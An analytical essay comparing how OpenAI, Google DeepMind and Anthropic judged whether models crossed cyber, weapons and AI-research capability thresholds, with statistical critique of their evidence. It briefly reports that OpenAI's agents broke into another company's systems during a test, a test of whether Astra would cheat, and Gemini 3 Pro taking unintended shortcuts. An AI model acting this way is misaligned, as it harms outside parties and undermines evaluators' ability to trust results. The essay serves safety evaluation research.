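A different set of tasks would have given a very different score. OpenAI tested whether Astra would cheat by giving it the hardest tasks from another benchmark, ExploitGym, including some that may be impossible. Astra didn't cheat, and it solved 1.3% of the samples, according to R&D World. An average of the two benchmarks would depend mostly on how many tasks came from each. OpenAI didn't need an average, because meeting either of the threshold's two conditions is enough to cross it, and the expert tests gave direct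 evidence about the first.

The decision in August guarded against a false pass, since OpenAI tightened its controls before it knew whether they were necessary. It is hard to tell how much this caution slowed the company down. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a type of training. But that pause followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI would probably have paused the run even if Astra had been clearly below the threshold, so most of the delay shouldn't be attributed to a possible false alarm.

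OpenAI also made the decision itself. Under its framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can approve or reject, with oversight from a board committee. In this case, the leadership accepted a costly recommendation.

### Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that in cybersecurity, the model had reached the alert threshold but not the critical capability level that the alert is meant to precede.

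The evidence came from two sets of challenges that Google DeepMind developed with an outside company. The older set has 50 challenges, each testing a single skill that can be a bottleneck in an attack. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest, which put it above the alert threshold. The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6. The newer set has 13 challenges, which are more realistic and require the model to carry out several stages of an attack in sequence. Gemini 3 Pro didn't complete any of them, and Google DeepMind took this as confirmation that the model was below the critical level.

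The model made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, and a single success counted as solving it. This lenient rule makes the score of zero more reassuring than a low average would be, especially where the model made many attempts. After 10 failures, the true success rate on a challenge could still be as high as 26%, compared with 1.5% after 200.

Experts made the final decision and chose how to score doubtful cases. On two of the 11 solved challenges, the model had found an unintended shortcut. The experts read the records, concluded that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way, and counted them. Automatically discarding runs with shortcuts would have given a score of 9 out of 12 instead of 11.

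A bigger problem is that the threshold and the newer test concern different things. Google's critical level is about how much a model helps attackers, and Google DeepMind says its cyber tests are meant to estimate how much the model would reduce the cost of an attack. A model could fail all 13 attacks because it can't do one step in each, yet still save a human attacker most of the work. The 11 out of 12 on single skills may therefore be better evidence of how much the model helps attackers than the 0 out of 13. To connect the newer test to the threshold, evaluators would need to measure how far the model got in each attack and how much time this would save a human attacker.

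Google DeepMind includes a safety margin in these decisions to allow for the limits of its tests and threat analysis, but the report doesn't give the margin's size. If the company can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it adds safeguards as though the model might have, which guards against a false pass. It also kept cyber safeguards in place for Gemini 3 Pro because the model had reached the alert threshold.

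Google DeepMind's assessments for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons show how changing a threshold can affect the result. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold, and at first the company couldn't rule out that it had also reached the critical level. The later Gemini 3 Pro did better on some biology benchmarks but was below the alert threshold. By then, the company had revised its framework, which it now considers better calibrated to real-world harm.

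The revision may well have been an improvement. Experts found that the model mostly saved time and added little to what was already on the web. But when a developer changes the model and the threshold together, outsiders can't tell from the verdict alone which change was responsible. Google DeepMind could have reported what the verdict on Gemini 3 Pro would have been under the old framework. It did keep its safeguards as a precaution, which limited the harm if the new threshold was too lenient.

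The report does give 95% intervals for AI research. Google DeepMind ran the model 24 times on each of five research tasks and calculated the intervals by resampling those runs. The intervals account for chance variation between runs but not for the choice of tasks. The total score was far enough below the alert threshold that wider intervals might not have changed the verdict.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 staff

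In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. The model had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR reviewed this decision in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which it sent to Anthropic in April.

For the most important question, staff had to forecast whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding, the model could directly replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%.

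Five of the 16 participants initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted the five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR proposed a more accurate summary, that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

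Following up with only one side biases the count, even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose one person in five would change their answer if asked again, whatever they said first. If Anthropic asked all 16 again, about one of the five higher answers would drop to the lowest and about two of the 11 lowest answers would rise, leaving about six higher answers. If it asked only the five, about four would remain. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five to change their minds, although it saw only summaries of the conversations.

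The wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was a main input for ruling the threshold in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered the framing, the follow-up and the small sample minor issues, and the coarse answers a significant one. Its earlier trials with software developers also made it skeptical that staff could accurately judge the effects of AI on their own work.

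The survey's main problem was that its lowest answer covered every probability from 0% to 50%. Surveying more people would not have helped, because even if 1,600 had all chosen that answer, Anthropic would still have known only that each put the chance somewhere in that range. METR recommended adding an answer such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

METR also disputed the step from the survey to the conclusion about risk. Even if AI can't fully replace researchers, it might run all the experiments, write all the code and analyze the results while people choose the direction. That could greatly speed up AI progress, so ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger.

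METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this judgment on its own evaluations and on months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that the model had automated a key field. Given only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed.

The outcome doesn't show that the survey was reliable. METR was reassured partly by what happened after the model's release, and a developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't have that evidence yet. If the same survey had been the main evidence about a more dangerous model, it could have produced the same answers.

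The review was not fully independent. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it made no redactions. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove only sensitive information.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

By August, Anthropic had more kinds of evidence about the same threshold. A model could reach it either by replacing the company's researchers or by doubling the rate of AI progress, so Anthropic had to rule out both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, uses the August report's approach and explains its main tests.

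Anthropic gave the most weight to its own staff's daily use of the models when judging whether they could replace researchers. It also developed a test called CoBench, in which the model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model then compares the answer with the cause the engineers identified.

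Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85% on CoBench. The blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores of 50.3% for Mythos 5, 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 62.8% for the unreleased Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company doesn't plan to release Model 2, but that makes little difference for this threshold, because the danger comes from using a model to do research inside the company.

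CoBench is a better basis than the February survey for ruling out the capability, partly because Anthropic stated the cut-off as a number. Finding the cause of a problem is only part of a researcher's job, so a score of 85% wouldn't prove that a model could replace a researcher. But if researchers must have this skill, a model that lacks it can't replace them, whatever else it can do.

The result depends heavily on the 85% cut-off, which Anthropic set by its own judgment. CoBench leaves out problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, so a score of 62.8% doesn't mean Model 2 fails on 37% of all problems of this kind. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the 22-point gap between Model 2 and the cut-off, since the standard error would have to be more than 13 points. An elicitation gap could explain it, since changing the scaffold alone has moved another Claude model's score by more than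 22 points.

Anthropic doesn't accept every CoBench result at face value either. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, but staff found it somewhat more useful for the kind of work CoBench tests. Mythos 5.1 may have scored lower because it conducted shorter investigations with the same token budget, which would be an elicitation problem, but Anthropic doubts that this had a large effect.

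The evidence about the pace of progress was less clear. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, and that it saw no sustained doubling it could attribute to AI. But the company was less confident than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests had saturated and it saw early signs of possible acceleration. Its measures of acceleration lag behind events, and the public version of its report omits many of them.

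Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, which seems to contradict Anthropic's conclusion. Kwa applied standard economic models to Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with the estimate, and it is of researchers' output, not the pace of progress. However, METR as an organization did find it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold.

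Anthropic also tracks progress with an index that combines many benchmarks into one number, and this index does have intervals. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 (95% interval 158.2 to 169.0). Mythos 5 scored 159.5 (156.3 to 165.5). Zvi estimates that 1.5 points correspond to about a month of progress, which would make the interval for Mythos 5.1 about seven months wide. Some of the error cancels when two models are scored on the same benchmarks, but it would still be hard to tell from the index whether progress had doubled between two releases.

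Those intervals may also be too narrow. Anthropic calculates them by repeatedly fitting the index to a random 80% of the benchmarks. If the index were a simple average, the results of these fits would vary less than results from a completely new set of benchmarks, by a factor of

√( (1 − 0.8) / 0.8 ) = 0.5

The correct interval would then be about twice as wide, though that factor is approximate because the index is more complicated than an average. A trend over many models is more reliable than a comparison of two, and Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on the trend.

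### Where an interval or a loss ratio could have changed the verdict

The table compares the four decisions. The last column lists the mistake each approach made less likely, whether or not the company intended this.

| Decision | Main evidence | Rule | Stated error | Less likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, cybersecurity | Working attacks in expert tests | Either of two conditions is enough | No interval | False pass |
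| Gemini 3 Pro, cybersecurity | 11 of 12 single skills, 0 of 13 complete attacks | One success solves a challenge, then experts decide | A safety margin of unstated size | False pass |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AI research | Survey of 16 staff | Staff put the chance below 50% | No interval | False alarm |
| August Risk Report, AI research | Daily use, CoBench, pace of progress | Either of two conditions is enough | Intervals for the capability index | False alarm |

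In September, once experts had seen the attacks work, Astra was so likely to have the capability that any reasonable loss ratio would have justified safeguards, so neither an interval nor a loss ratio would have changed the decision. A loss ratio would have been more useful in early August. If OpenAI had then thought there was a 20% chance that Astra was Critical, any ratio above 4 would have justified the precautions.

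For Opus 4.6, setting any loss ratio above 1 would have shown that the survey couldn't support a pass. At a ratio of 10, for example, the pass/fail line is a probability of 9.1%. Staff who all thought the probability was 30% would still have chosen the lowest answer, and Anthropic would have passed a model that needed safeguards. With METR's "<1%" option, the survey could have supported a pass at ratios up to 99, if the staff's estimates were accurate.

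The verdict for Gemini 3 Pro depends on how many complete attacks a model at the critical level would manage. If the 13 challenges are independent, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar challenges that Gemini 3 Pro could solve is 21%. With a flat prior, the probability that the true share exceeds x is (1 − x)¹⁴.

| Share of challenges solved at the critical level | Probability that Gemini 3 Pro exceeds it | Loss ratio at which the verdict changes |
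|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.006% | About 16,000 |
| 20% | 4.4% | 22 |
| 10% | 23% | 3.4 |
| 5% | 49% | 1.1 |

If a dangerous model would complete half of the attacks, 13 failures are very strong evidence of safety. If completing one in ten would be dangerous, 13 failures aren't enough to pass the model at a loss ratio of 10. Google DeepMind didn't publish a figure for the critical level. The question was less urgent because it kept safeguards in place, so the public would still have had some protection if the model had been wrongly passed.

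The August Risk Report would have gained the most from a stated interval, because "not yet twice as fast" could describe either a result that rules out a doubling or one that calls for safeguards. Suppose Anthropic's best estimate was that AI had made progress 1.5 times as fast. With a standard error of 0.3, the chance of a true doubling was about 5%, and Anthropic could have ruled it out at a loss ratio of 10. With a standard error of 0.5, the chance was about 16%, and Anthropic would have needed safeguards at the same loss ratio.

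The loss ratio for this threshold might also be fairly low. Zvi quotes Anthropic as saying that a doubling is a possible early warning, not proof that the danger has arrived. The company is more worried about AI research that speeds itself up until it produces at least a thousandfold gain within a year. Missing the doubling for a few months would therefore be less harmful than missing that later stage, unless the later stage followed too quickly for anyone to react.

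### Expert judgment or a fixed rule

The case for expert judgment is that experts can notice what a score leaves out. OpenAI's experts tested Astra on targets that ExploitBench didn't cover. Google DeepMind's experts read the records of successful runs and decided whether the successes were genuine. A formula applied to a saturated or contaminated suite would have missed both kinds of evidence, even with an accurate standard error.

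Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 for biological weapons is a stronger example. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where the company considers anything above 0.80 notable. On a virology test with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. It also exceeded the company's benchmark on a test relevant to the company's higher threshold, which concerns replacing the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons. A rule based only on these scores might have placed the model above that threshold.

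People who worked with the model on longer projects found serious weaknesses. It rarely produced new ideas, presented overly optimistic plans and made errors that only a specialist would catch. No expert gave it the highest rating, for help comparable to a world-leading expert's. Anthropic therefore judged the model to be below the higher threshold, but applied stricter biology safeguards than it uses for weaker models. Anthropic already treated the model as over the lower threshold, so it didn't matter whether the 0.81 was really above 0.80.

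Expert judgment is also a measurement and has its own errors. On a scale from 0 to 4, two chemistry experts gave Mythos 5.1 a 3, meaning it was about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0. The mean is 2, with a standard error of 1, so three other experts could easily have given a different impression. The survey about Opus 4.6 had the weaknesses of a badly designed test, including a scale that couldn't measure the difference that mattered.

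Supporters of fixed rules are more concerned about incentives. Zvi argues that developers should honor their thresholds even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, because people rushing to release a model will find reasons to make an exception. He thinks developers should be able to relax their rules, since they would otherwise avoid making strict ones, but that they should need much stronger reasons to do so, especially when a decision is pending.

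Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons illustrates his concern. It used to cover AI that can "significantly help" people who want to make such weapons. The Next Web reports that the new version covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In the August report, Anthropic wrote that its models may significantly help such people but don't meet the new threshold. The old wording might have led to the opposite verdict.

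A reasonable argument for the new wording is that if a lack of specialists is the main obstacle to making new weapons, a threshold about replacing specialists is closer to the real danger. Zvi accepts this as the primary scenario but worries that Anthropic will overlook other ways a model could help make weapons. An outside reviewer could have judged whether the evidence justified the change. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the power to request an external review of the report but hadn't done so.

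Developers could keep most of the benefits of both approaches by letting experts overrule the formula in only one direction. If the suite's upper bound is above the cut-off, the model doesn't pass, even if experts find the result unconvincing. If the bound is below the cut-off, experts can still refuse a pass because of something the suite didn't measure. This makes false passes less likely but causes more false alarms. Under such a rule, Anthropic's experts couldn't have cleared Mythos 5.1 if its automated scores had been the agreed test. The company would first have had to develop a better test, which may be impractical when the missing ability is something like good scientific judgment.

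When no good test exists, a developer can make the experts' judgment more precise. Each of the 16 people in the Opus 4.6 survey could have written down a probability before discussing it with anyone. If the average had been 6%, Anthropic could have passed the model at a loss ratio of 10 but not at 20, where the cutoff is 4.8%. Because the question was about the next three months, Anthropic would have known by the summer which forecasts were accurate and could have given those people's estimates more weight for the next model.
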